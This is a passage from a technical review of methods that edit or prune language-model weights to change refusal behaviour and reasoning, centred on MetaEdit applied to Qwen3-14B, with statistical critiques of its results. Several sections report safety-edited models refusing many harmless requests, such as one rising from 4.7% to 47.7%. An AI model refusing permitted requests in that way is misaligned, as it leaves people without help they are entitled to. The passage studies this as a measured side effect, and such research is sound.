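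The garbling does not prove that examples are a worse guide than a description. Wanda and ActSVD can also select weights needed for ordinary writing, and Wei and colleagues used a second set of scores to guard against this. MetaEdit's control sentences give its ranking some similar protection. Wanda and ActSVD appear to have none in this comparison, because each uses only one group of examples.

A closer baseline would take the gradient of the loss on actual refusals, as SNIP and B-TAP do with example answers, and then apply MetaEdit's two selection stages. It would differ from MetaEdit only in computing the gradient from examples instead of a description. None of the four methods in the comparison uses this kind of gradient.

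Random selection is a weak control here, as it was for Orgad and colleagues. The random rows also come from all parts of the network, whereas MetaEdit's may cluster in certain layers or matrices. A fairer control would remove as many random rows from each matrix as MetaEdit does, or remove the next-ranked group of rows.

The experiment's best evidence that the Reader contributes something is a comparison that keeps the descriptions and the selection rule but computes the gradient on the original Qwen3-14B. This version also did not produce the intended separation. The descriptions and the rule are therefore not sufficient, and the Reader's training must have changed which rows the method selects.

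The Reader's contribution is less clear. Its training taught it to connect updates with descriptions, but also to answer questions about updates in a particular style. The original model has no such training, so it may assign the target sentence a low probability, and much of its gradient may reflect the style. A second Reader, trained for just as long on descriptions assigned to the wrong updates, would learn the style without the connection. If its gradient separated the two directions as well as the first Reader's, the result would not depend on the ability to read updates.

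### Why refusals may have moved against the estimate

One explanation is that zeroing a row is too large a change for the first-order estimate. The estimate here predicts a rise in the loss, so the loss would have to curve downward to reverse it, unlike in the first section's example. For the invented row with D = −0.5, a reversal requires an average curvature below −0.2 along the path to zero (own arithmetic). Downward curvature is possible because the Reader has learned to deny any change when nothing is mounted, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss for the target description. Interactions among the 10,445 rows removed together could have a similar effect.

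The second explanation is that the gradient comes from the Reader, while the rows come from the original model. On a given row, the change that makes the Reader more likely to report a lesson in refusing might make the original model less likely to refuse. One vector in *Dreaming Vectors* showed such a reversal, but here the reversal would have to hold on average over thousands of rows and for both descriptions.

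The code may also use the opposite sign from the paper, since some programs compute the gradient of ln p instead of −ln p. With that gradient, the most negative values would belong to rows whose removal makes the description more probable, which would resolve the puzzle. A wording error is unlikely, because Chen and colleagues mention the negative values in the main text, a figure caption and the appendix. Their description of the code release lists data-preparation scripts, changes to a training library and reference settings, but no pruning script. Searches turned up neither the repository nor a later version of the paper.

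A reversed sign could also affect the signed edits, which use the same gradient formula. If both experiments share the code that computes the gradient, the signed edits would have moved the model away from their target descriptions. The explanation is therefore most plausible if the reversal occurs only in the pruning code.

Finally, the sign may have no consistent effect. The two descriptions produce different pools of 50,000 rows, which could explain the difference in refusals regardless of which rows the second stage selects. The result could also be partly due to chance. If the meaning of the sentences had no effect, and each refusal rate were equally likely to rise or fall, both rates would still move in the direction described one time in four.

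The chance of a lucky result may have been higher than this. Chen and colleagues refer to "the new signed MetaEdit conditions", which suggests that they tried an earlier rule, though they don't describe one. If they chose between two unrelated rules, the chance that at least one would give the expected directions by luck is about 44% (own arithmetic). That calculation ignores the size of the changes, and the increase under the safety description is fairly large. Choosing the rule on one set of prompts and reporting results on another would remove the concern.

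Several inexpensive controls could distinguish these explanations:

| Control | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Mount the pruning itself on the Reader, as an update, and measure the loss on the description | A higher loss would agree with the estimate and point to a mismatch between the Reader's reports and the original model's behaviour. A lower loss would point to curvature or a sign error. |
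| Shrink the selected rows by 0.1% and compare the change in the Reader's loss with −D/1,000 | A change of the right size in the wrong direction would indicate a sign error. |
| Shrink the rows in the original model by 10%, 50% and 100%, and count refusals each time | Refusals that first fell and then rose would suggest that complete removal is too large for the estimate. |
| Zero the rows with the most positive D from the same pools | If refusals moved the same way as before, the sign would not explain the result. |
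| Zero several random sets of rows from the same pools | The spread would show how large a difference can arise without the second stage. |

The first control is to score the complete pruning edit directly with the Reader, without relying on a gradient. The Reader was trained on weight updates, and pruning is one, equal to minus the original weights on the selected rows and zero elsewhere. The Reader's training included no updates of this form, so the score could be unreliable, but a forward pass on the description takes almost no compute.

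A signed edit toward the safety description would also help. It would change the same rows in the direction that lowers the description's loss, and its step could be small enough for the estimate to hold. If it also raised refusals, moving these rows in either direction would have the same effect, and any disturbance to them might be enough to raise refusals. Chen and colleagues test signed edits only on mathematics and tool use.

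### Measurements the test leaves out

The safety description has two parts, and the refusal results don't cover the part stating that the model should answer harmless requests helpfully and should not over-refuse. The prompt pool includes 350 harmless prompts, 250 from XSTest and 100 from JailbreakBench, but there are no results on them for the new MetaEdit conditions. The near-zero garbling result also applies only to harmful prompts.

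The missing results could change the interpretation of the 6.2-point increase. The model could refuse 64.1% of harmful prompts because it distinguishes dangerous requests more accurately, or because it has become more likely to refuse any request. Orgad and colleagues found that their pruned Llama refused most harmless questions about finance, which a test on harmful prompts alone would have missed. With the existing pool of 350 prompts, an increase in over-refusal from 5% to 10% would be about 2.5 standard errors (own arithmetic), so a test could detect a large increase but might miss a small one.

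*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a fuller procedure. Several language models from different families vote on whether an answer to a harmful prompt complies, and a separate test measures refusals of harmless XSTest prompts. According to human labels, 88% of the answers that the vote marked as compliant were compliant, and the vote found 92% of all compliant answers. Applying this procedure to the saved answers from the original and pruned models would reduce the dependence on refusal phrases without requiring new edits.

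Chen and colleagues do not report how well the pruned models reason either. They test mathematics and tool use after signed edits, which use different rankings to select 2,089 rows and remove none. Those scores are weak evidence of how well a model reasons with 10,445 rows set to zero. A pruned model could write fluent text and still make more mistakes in a long calculation.

The experiment also uses only one wording for each description, and the two are not closely matched. The safety description has two sentences and discusses harmless requests, while the opposite description is a single sentence about dangerous ones. Part of the gradient for the safety description therefore concerns how to mention harmless requests. A better-matched pair would differ only in a few words, such as "more likely to refuse" and "less likely to refuse". Repeating the experiment with ten paraphrases of each description,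 combined with several of the 224 questions used to train the Reader, would show whether the selected rows and the refusal rates depend on the phrasing.

All the results come from one model, Qwen3-14B, and one trained Reader. Testing another model would require new updates and a new Reader. Training a second Reader for Qwen3-14B would take less work, because it could reuse the existing updates and change only the order of the training examples. If the two Readers chose largely different rows for the same sentence, the selection would depend partly on chance differences in training.

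## What stronger refusal costs in harmless requests and reasoning

Pruning for the safety description raised Qwen3-14B's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 6.2 points, but that rate doesn't measure the edit's side effects. A safety edit can also make a model refuse harmless requests, give more wrong answers, or fail to finish its answers.

Tests on harmful prompts can't show whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, become worse at solving hard problems or stopped finishing long solutions. A refusal takes a sentence or two and no calculation, so a model can still refuse after losing either of the last two abilities. Benchmark accuracy is affected by all three problems but doesn't separate them, because a model scores zero on a maths question whether it declines to answer, gets it wrong or runs out of tokens.

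### Confining an edit to a refusal circuit

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, try to limit refusals of harmless requests by changing only weights involved in refusing. In their method, C-ΔΘ, they first look for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. They run the model twice on each harmful prompt, adding the opening words of a refusal in one run and of a compliant answer in the other. They then use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients to estimate how much each hidden neuron in the multilayer perceptrons contributes to the difference in next-token probabilities. This technique combines gradients from points between the two runs, which should make it less sensitive to curvature than MetaEdit's single gradient.

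The researchers rank the neurons across all layers and keep the top 15% or 20%. Each neuron has one column in the down matrix, which carries its activity to the rest of the network. The columns for the selected neurons hold less than 5% of the model's weights.

Next, they fine-tune two copies of the model on the harmful prompts. One copy (θ⁺) learns to begin with a refusal and the other (θ⁻) learns to begin with compliance. After each backward pass, they set the gradient to zero outside the selected columns, so no other weights can change. The edited weights are

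θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where α sets the strength. Without the restriction to a circuit, this is contrastive weight steering, and the main control applies that method to all the columns of the same matrices. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned each method to refuse a similar share of harmful prompts. The table shows refusals of harmful prompts, then of harmless ones, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

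| Category | Original model | Steering without a circuit | C-ΔΘ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 42.2%, 1.2% | 86.0%, 15.4% | 83.6%, 2.6% |
| Hate | 61.8%, 1.4% | 79.6%, 0.8% | 83.6%, 1.0% |
| Health | 12.2%, 1.2% | 49.2%, 13.8% | 51.4%, 10.8% |
| Legal | 4.4%, 1.2% | 46.8%, 7.6% | 42.6%, 6.2% |
| Sexual | 8.4%, 1.2% | 63.6%, 3.8% | 63.8%, 7.2% |

Averaged over the five categories, both methods refuse 65.0% of harmful prompts, but the circuit refuses fewer harmless ones (5.6% against 8.3%). Nearly all of that benefit comes from crime, where the circuit's refusal rate on harmless prompts is 12.8 points lower. Without crime, the averages for harmless prompts are 6.3% and 6.5%. The circuit does worse on sexual content. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, C-ΔΘ refuses about 3 points more harmful prompts on average and 0.4 points more harmless ones (own arithmetic).

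The tuning may have favoured C-ΔΘ. Kasliwal and colleagues say they measured harmless refusals only after tuning each method, yet they chose α for C-ΔΘ under a cap on harmless refusals of 10%, or 15% for health and legal prompts. If the control had no such cap, that could partly explain its 15.4% harmless refusal rate for crime. They also ran each setting with only one random seed, so a second run might change which method does better in categories where the results are close.

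In another control, the researchers edited the lowest-ranked columns instead of the circuit, with the same data and strength. Llama then refused harmful prompts about 20 percentage points less often on average than with the circuit. In Gemma the gap was only 3.6 points (own calculation). For harmful health prompts, editing Gemma's lowest-ranked columns produced more refusals than editing the circuit (62.6% against 52.2%), and also more refusals of harmless ones (26.4% against 9.6%). The ranking clearly matters in Llama, but the evidence from Gemma is weaker.

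C-ΔΘ barely changed either model's scores for general knowledge or school mathematics. Llama's instruction-following score fell by up to 8.5 points, and pruning by Orgad and colleagues also reduced instruction following more than other abilities. The edits were less selective than their category names suggest. On SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of unsafe requests, the crime edit raised Llama's refusals in the legal categories from 65% to 100%.

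### Leaving harmless activations unchanged

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, build the protection of harmless requests into the intervention itself. Instead of a fixed refusal vector r, AlphaSteer adds λΔh to each activation h, where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix, so the added vector depends on the prompt. Let the columns of H_b be activations from harmless prompts and those of H_m activations from harmful ones. The researchers look for a Δ that satisfies

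ΔH_b = 0 and ΔH_m ≈ R

where every column of R is the refusal vector. The first condition means that each row of Δ lies in the null space of H_b, the set of directions at right angles to all the harmless activations. To enforce it, the researchers use a projection P that removes every other direction from an activation. They then fit Δ to the harmful prompts by least squares.

If activations had only two coordinates and the harmless ones all lay along the first, such as (1, 0) and (3, 0), P would delete the first coordinate. A harmful activation of (2, 1) would become (0, 1), which Δ could map to r. A new harmless prompt with the activation (2, 0.1) would then receive 0.1r, a slight push toward refusal.

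In practice, harmless activations rarely leave a direction completely empty, so the researchers treat the directions where these activations are smallest as empty. The protection is therefore approximate, but it worked well in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests used seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal vector added to everything | AlphaSteer |
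|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 48.0% | 100% | 91.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% | 4.0% | 91.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81% | 65% | 84% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 45% | 37% | 46% |

The drop on XSTest is three of the 250 harmless prompts (own arithmetic). With the unrestricted vector, the model resisted every jailbreak but answered almost none of these prompts.

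Sheng and colleagues also tested a rival method that adds a refusal vector only when a prompt resembles known harmful ones. With this method, Llama scored zero on both mathematics tests, which they attribute to it misclassifying maths problems as malicious prompts. Refusing harmless questions can therefore look like a loss of reasoning ability.

AlphaSteer's effect on reasoning models is unknown. It builds its protected set from activations at the last token of each prompt, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The activations at those tokens could fall outside the protected set.

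The same projection could protect harmless requests in a signed edit. Replacing a row's gradient g with gP would leave that row's output unchanged for the harmless activations used to build P, if the layers below did not change (own derivation). This would require harmless examples, which MetaEdit is designed to work without. The projection would not help with pruning, which sets whole rows to zero.

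### The safety tax

Even a model that answers every harmless question may answer fewer of them correctly after safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in large reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned all the weights of three models with 32 billion weights each, all built from the same Qwen model, making five passes over 1,000 safety examples.

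The researchers compared two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of thinking and an immediate refusal. The other is a sample from SafeChain, which has long reasoning before each answer. They measured safety by a harmful score, which is the percentage of answers that a classifier labelled harmful when the model was asked 1,000 harmful questions. Both refusals and useless answers lower this score. They measured reasoning with AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500.

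| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, the reasoning model | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than Qwen was before any reasoning training. SafeChain did much less damage to reasoning but also improved safety less.

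For the other two models, Huang and colleagues measured reasoning with GPQA alone. DirectRefusal lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score by only one point and reduced its harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain and became no safer, with a harmful score of 30.5 compared with 29.5 before. The loss of reasoning thus depends on both the model and the data, and this loss does not guarantee any gain in safety.

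The large loss after DirectRefusal may partly reflect a habit of thinking briefly, as the model does in every training example. A model that thought this briefly on a competition problem could fail even if it still had the ability to solve it. Comparing the length of the models' working before and after training would help to test this. The study also leaves out harmless requests, so it can't show whether the safer models refused too many of them.

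### Attempts to avoid the tax

One proposed remedy is to freeze the weights that matter most for reasoning and train the others on safety examples. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes such a method, RPSA. It chooses which weights to freeze using the diagonal of the Fisher information, which for each weight is the average squared gradient of the log-likelihood. If this value is high, a small change in the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions.

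Freezing weights can reduce the damage but isn't guaranteed to prevent it. A frozen weight still receives inputs from layers that are changing, and scoring weights one at a time misses their joint effects. The main comparison by Xie and colleagues doesn't include RPSA, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning ability this approach preserves.

Their own method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), changes the data instead. They suspect that safety examples harm reasoning because other models or people wrote them, in a style unlike the target model's. In DGR, the target model rephrases the thinking and the answers in its own words. They keep the original text if a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or includes comments about the rewriting task.

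They tested this on s1.1-7B, which averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests before safety training. The last column is calculated for this report.

| Safety dataset | After ordinary training | After training with DGR | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

DGR reduces the loss in reasoning, but 9 to 16 points of it remain. The average safety score stayed above 96% with all three datasets. Reasoning improved most with DirectRefusal, where the original thinking is short and fixed. Rewriting probably made that thinking longer and more varied, which could explain some of the improvement whether or not the new wording suited the model.

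These scores are harder to interpret because thinking and answer together were limited to 5,000 tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before safety training, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%. On the mathematics test MATH500, s1.1-7B scored 81.4% against 19.2%. It may have run out of tokens on many MMLU-Pro questions, in which case the averages mix wrong answers with unfinished ones.

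Two related papers also report smaller losses. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a model toward refusal so that it writes its own safety reasoning, then trains it on what it wrote. Its tests include Qwen3 models, the family MetaEdit edits. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) limits the rank of the weight update. It finds that full fine-tuning on safety data makes relatively high-rank changes, and that LoRA achieves similar safety while keeping reasoning close to the original level.

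Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, try to resolve the conflict between safety and reasoning at each training step. They use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, and mix harmful prompts with mathematics, coding and other problems. If g_s is the gradient of the safety loss and g_r that of the reasoning loss, a negative inner product means that a step toward safety would harm reasoning. In that case they replace g_s with

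g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning. For example, if g_r is (2, 0) and g_s is (−3, 4), the inner product is −6 and the corrected gradient is (0, 4). The step toward safety then leaves the reasoning loss unchanged to first order.

Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the tax, but their proof leaves second-order terms that can accumulate over training. The bound on these terms grows with the square of the learning rate. The gradient also comes from a sample of problems, so it may not protect abilities that the sample leaves out.

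Average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge barely changed, going from 65.5% to 64.8% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14B version. The projection explains only part of this stability. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500, and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

The base model and tests probably matter too. Ordinary training on STAR-1 lowered this 7B model's average by only 4 points, compared with 17 points for s1.1-7B in Xie and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different tests, but there seems to have been less loss for SAVeR² to prevent.

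The safety rewards are also less objective than the term "verifiable rewards" in the method's full name might suggest, because Sun and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o to grade the answers. Training can therefore reinforce the grader's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one from a simple deterministic function, such as one that checks a numerical answer or runs a program, instead of a large model.

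The main remaining drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests. The 7B model refused 4.7% of them before training and 47.7% afterwards. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training reduced this to 22.3%, still almost five times the original rate. The safety scores reported alongside the reasoning results match the version trained without those prompts, so the model that kept its reasoning ability appears to be the one that refused almost half of the harmless requests. The main results give no reasoning scores for the version trained with them.

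### Pruned models that fail to stop

Pruning can lower a reasoning model's score even when its reasoning contains the right answer, because an answer counts as correct only if the model commits to it. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned six reasoning models to save computation rather than to change behaviour, setting between 10% and 70% of the weights in their linear layers to zero. They found that heavily pruned models often repeat earlier reasoning until they reach the 16,384-token limit.

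The effect is large for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on AIME-25, a set of competition problems. The last column divides the second by the third (own arithmetic).

| Weights removed | Correct answers | Finished answers | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 87.5% | 62% |
| 50% | 35.8% | 63.3% | 57% |
| 60% | 26.7% | 39.2% | 68% |

Accuracy among finished answers stays fairly steady while the overall score halves. Counting only finished answers makes the pruned models look better than they are, because the problems they finish are probably easier. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this bias by looking only at MATH-500 problems that the unpruned model solved. For the 7B version, increasing sparsity from 50% to 60% raised unfinished answers from 3.8% to 16.8%, while finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

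At 60% sparsity, 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished answers on MATH-500 already contained the correct result, which typically appeared about 13% of the way through. Raising the token limit to 65,536 cut the share of unfinished answers on AIME-25 at 50% sparsity from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy hardly changed.

The researchers also gave the pruned 7B models the unpruned model's reasoning, up to the point where it stopped. At 50% and 60% sparsity, the pruned models assigned the end-of-thinking marker a probability above 0.92. They could identify a good place to stop, but when generating their own reasoning they often entered a loop before reaching one. At 70% sparsity the probability fell to about 0.04, so pruning had also damaged their ability to identify the stopping point.

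Failure to stop doesn't fully explain the pruned model's lower scores. A steering vector built from the difference between answers that finish and answers that loop raised the 14B model's average on three benchmarks from 60.2% to 63.9% at 50% sparsity, and from 44.0% to 47.1% at 60%. The unpruned model scored 71.9%, so by this report's calculation, steering recovered about a third of the loss at 50% sparsity and about a ninth at 60%. Some of the remaining loss may come from loops that the vector failed to prevent.

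Pruning aimed at behaviour removes far fewer weights than the pruning Nguyen and colleagues tested. Orgad and colleagues removed at most 0.001%, and the largest MetaEdit edit removes roughly 0.4% to 1.3% of Qwen3-14B's weights (own arithmetic). The lowest level Nguyen and colleagues tested was 10%, about 8 to 26 times MetaEdit's. At 10%, one small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, finished about as many answers as it did before pruning and lost no accuracy on average. If only the number of weights removed mattered, MetaEdit would be unlikely to cause looping.

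The choice of weights also matters. Pruning for efficiency removes the weights whose removal is expected to change a layer's output least, whereas B-TAP and MetaEdit target a behaviour or its description. The pruned Llama's refusals of harmless financial questions show that even B-TAP's tiny edit can have a large side effect. The 1,024-token limit in MetaEdit's refusal test would hide any looping.

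### Measurements needed to judge the cost

A fair assessment would run the original and edited models on the same prompts with the same settings and report at least the following results.

| Measurement | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| Refusals, compliant answers and garbled answers on harmful prompts | Fewer harmful answers may mean more broken text, not more refusals. |
| Refusals on several sets of harmless prompts | The SAVeR² model trained with extra harmless prompts refused 10% of one set and 39% of another. |
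| Accuracy on difficult problems, with refusals counted separately from wrong answers | A model that refuses maths problems may still be able to solve them. |
| Finished answers under a generous token limit, and accuracy among them | Lost accuracy may come from looping, wrong reasoning or both. |
| All of the above for a rival edit with the same refusal rate on harmful prompts | An edit can appear cheaper simply because it is weaker. |
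| Results from several training runs, if the edit involves training | Small differences between methods may not survive a second run. |

For MetaEdit's safety edit, Chen and colleagues report results only for the first row.

The tests also need to be large enough to detect a rise in refusals of harmless requests or a drop in reasoning scores. Detecting a rise in these refusals from 5% to 8% with 80% probability takes about 1,050 prompts if the two models' answers are independent, and fewer if the models usually agree (own arithmetic). AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Sampling several answers to each problem makes the score less dependent on randomness in the model's responses, but it doesn't show how the model would do on other problems.

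## Signed edits toward a described way of reasoning or using tools

Chen and colleagues use signed edits to encourage habits that should improve performance, such as checking each result in a calculation or choosing the right software tool. These edits shift the chosen rows slightly instead of removing them, and they need no example problems.

### Choosing the rows and taking the step

Selection has only one stage here. Chen and colleagues rank all the candidate rows by gradient percentile, as in the first stage of pruning, but without the over-refusal control. For tool use, the row's score is

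score = P(target) × [1 − the larger of P(no change), P(random)]

Mathematics has two target descriptions, one about planning and verifying and one about organising work into sub-goals. The score is

score = P(plan and verify) × [1 − the larger of P(no change), P(random)] × [1 + 0.5 × P(sub-goals)]

A row at 0.95 for planning and verifying, 0.40 for no change and 0.55 for noise would score 0.43 without the sub-goal bonus. With the bonus, it would score 0.60 at a sub-goal percentile of 0.80 and 0.47 at a percentile of 0.20. The bonus affects only which rows are chosen, and the step follows the gradient of the plan-and-verify description.

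The 2,089 highest-scoring rows, or 0.1% of the total, then change according to

new row = original row − 0.35 × gradient for that row

The chosen rows contain between 11 and 36 million weights, depending on which matrices they come from (own arithmetic).

The paper doesn't give the length of the gradients, so it is unclear how far the weights move. The loss formula sums over the tokens in the description, but training code often averages over them instead, which would make the step 25 times smaller for a 25-token sentence. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one the code uses. Chen and colleagues fixed the strength and the size of the bonus before running the tests, so they didn't tune either one on the test scores.

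### Naming a procedure or only an outcome

Chen and colleagues compare two kinds of description. A procedure-level description names specific habits. For mathematics, these include setting intermediate goals and checking results against the problem's conditions. For tool use, they include choosing the exact function, supplying valid arguments, clarifying missing requirements and avoiding needless calls. An outcome-level description mentions only better performance, as in "It would make me better at solving mathematical problems correctly".

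The researchers rescale the outcome-level edit so that both edits have the same length (the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes). Without this step, one description might do better only because its gradient was longer.

The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of specificity from the effect of phrasing. The procedure-level sentences begin "The update made me" and describe a completed change, while the outcome-level sentences begin "It would make me" and sound like predictions. The Reader may respond differently to the two phrasings, regardless of which habits they mention.

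A third condition, the direct prompt, leaves the weights unchanged and puts the description in the system prompt. This may be a weak test of prompting if the description was still worded as a report about an update rather than as a plain instruction to the model.

### Accuracy in mathematics

The tests are GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems, and MATH-500. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Chen and colleagues report. The last three columns give the number of expressions of each kind per 1,000 generated tokens.

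| Method | GSM8K correct | MATH-500 correct | Backtracking | Verification | Sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,250 (94.77%) | 414 (82.8%) | 0.327 | 0.563 | 5.390 |
| Direct prompt | 1,251 (94.84%) | 413 (82.6%) | 0.350 | 0.704 | 5.740 |
| Outcome-level edit | 1,243 (94.24%) | 414 (82.8%) | 0.508 | 0.583 | 5.667 |
| Procedure-level edit | 1,253 (95.00%) | 415 (83.0%) | 0.687 | 0.577 | 6.015 |

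The procedure-level edit has the highest accuracy on both tests, but it beats the original model by only three problems on GSM8K and one on MATH-500. Even if those four answers were the only ones that changed, a result that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight (two-sided sign test, own arithmetic). Other answers probably changed in both directions, which makes the evidence weaker.

The largest gap, ten GSM8K problems, is between the two edits. If their answers differed on 40 problems, the gap would be about 1.6 standard errors (own arithmetic), so it doesn't establish that naming a procedure helps.

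The tests also leave little room for improvement, since the original model fails only 69 problems on GSM8K and 86 on MATH-500. They also cannot rule out some damage, because the 95% interval for the change on MATH-500 runs from a loss of about 4.5 points to a gain of about 4.9 if the answers are treated as independent samples (own arithmetic).

### Changes in the written reasoning

The edit had a much clearer effect on how the model writes. Backtracking expressions, where the model goes back over an earlier step, became about twice as frequent, and sub-goal expressions rose by 12%. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the two tests together would contain about 600 backtracking expressions before the edit and 1,250 after it (own arithmetic). Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large, unless a few repetitive answers account for most of it.

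The edit raised verification only slightly, from 0.563 to 0.577, although checking results is central to the target description. Giving the model the same description as a direct prompt raised it to 0.704, ten times the increase.

The description behind the outcome-level edit mentions no habits, yet the edit produced half of the procedure-level edit's rise in backtracking and 44% of its rise in sub-goals (own arithmetic). Both edits may share a component that favours reporting any improvement, and this component might affect the model's style. Alternatively, almost any disturbance of these rows may make the model hesitate more. The heavily pruned models that Nguyen and colleagues studied often went back over earlier reasoning without making progress.

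Chen and colleagues take the rise in backtracking and sub-goals as evidence that the edit produces the intended reasoning process. Counting these expressions can't establish that, because a model can write "wait, let me reconsider" and then repeat the same step. A better measure would be how often backtracking turns a wrong intermediate result into a right one. The paper also doesn't report answer lengths, which would show whether the edited model simply writes more.

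### Where the tool-use gain comes from

The second test is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, designed it to measure how well models call external functions, from single calls to longer tasks with several steps. The version used here has 5,106 cases in five scored categories:

- Agentic tasks require web search or a memory that the model can consult.
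- Multi-turn tasks are conversations in which the model must make calls over several turns.
- Non-live and live tasks are mostly single requests, with curated and user-contributed functions respectively.
- Hallucination tasks offer no suitable function, so the model should refrain from calling one.

| Score | Original model | Direct prompt | Outcome-level edit | Procedure-level edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
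| Agentic | 15.93% | 17.22% | 19.44% | 22.30% |
| Multi-turn | 35.38% | 35.88% | 37.00% | 36.38% |
| Non-live | 84.71% | 84.60% | 84.48% | 84.69% |
| Live | 81.35% | 82.61% | 82.31% | 81.94% |
| Hallucination | 80.99% | 83.72% | 81.30% | 81.07% |
| Overall | 41.69% | 42.75% | 43.68% | 44.60% |

EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the documentation for a separate evaluation tool, gives the weights in the overall score as 40% for agentic, 30% for multi-turn and 10% for each of the other three categories. These weights reproduce all four overall scores to within rounding, so multiplying each category's change by its weight gives its contribution to the overall change (own arithmetic).

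| Contribution to the overall gain, in points | Direct prompt | Outcome-level edit | Procedure-level edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | +0.52 | +1.40 | +2.55 |
| Multi-turn | +0.15 | +0.49 | +0.30 |
| Non-live | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Live | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Hallucination | +0.27 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Total | +1.06 | +1.99 | +2.91 |

Agentic tasks account for 2.55 points of the 2.91-point gain, or about 88%. If the five categories were weighted equally, the gain would be 1.6 points. The multi-turn improvement is eight more successes in 800 conversations, compared with 13 more for the outcome-level edit.

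The hallucination scores follow the same pattern as verification in mathematics. The procedure-level description includes avoiding needless calls, and the hallucination category tests a closely related skill. The edit raised the score by 0.08 points, while the direct prompt raised it by 2.73.

### Sampling noise

The agentic score gives web search and memory equal weight, judging by the sample output in EvalScope's documentation. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, a page of statistics on the benchmark, lists 155 questions for each of three kinds of memory. If there are also 100 questions for each of two kinds of web search, and success rates are similar for web search and memory, the edit's gain of 6.37 points has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which puts it 2.7 standard errors above zero (own arithmetic).

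This calculation treats every question as independent, which probably makes the standard error too small. The three memory sets have identical average, minimum and maximum prompt lengths, so they are likely to be the same 155 questions with different storage systems. If a model always succeeded or failed on all versions of a question together, and the same were true of web search, the standard error would be about 3.6 points and the gain only 1.8 standard errors. The true standard error is probably between these two estimates. Comparing the two models question by question could reduce the noise, but would require the individual results.

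For the overall score, the same two assumptions give standard errors of about 1.2 and 2.0 points. The 2.91-point gain over the original model is between 1.4 and 2.4 standard errors. The 0.92-point advantage over the outcome-level edit is less than one standard error under either assumption, so it is also weak evidence for using detailed descriptions.

Chen and colleagues report one score for each condition, but the models sample their answers at a temperature of 0.6, so repeated runs would help. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes 60,000 attempts at software tasks by three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. The paper warns that reported gains of two or three points may be noise.

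Web search also adds variation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists external services among the causes of inconsistent results, alongside sampling and scoring design. BFCL's searches go through a paid service, and according to EvalScope, scores may drop to zero if the account runs out of credit. A few failed searches during the original model's run could therefore look like an improvement from the edit. Separate scores for web search and memory would show how much of the gain depends on this service.

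### Asking for missing information

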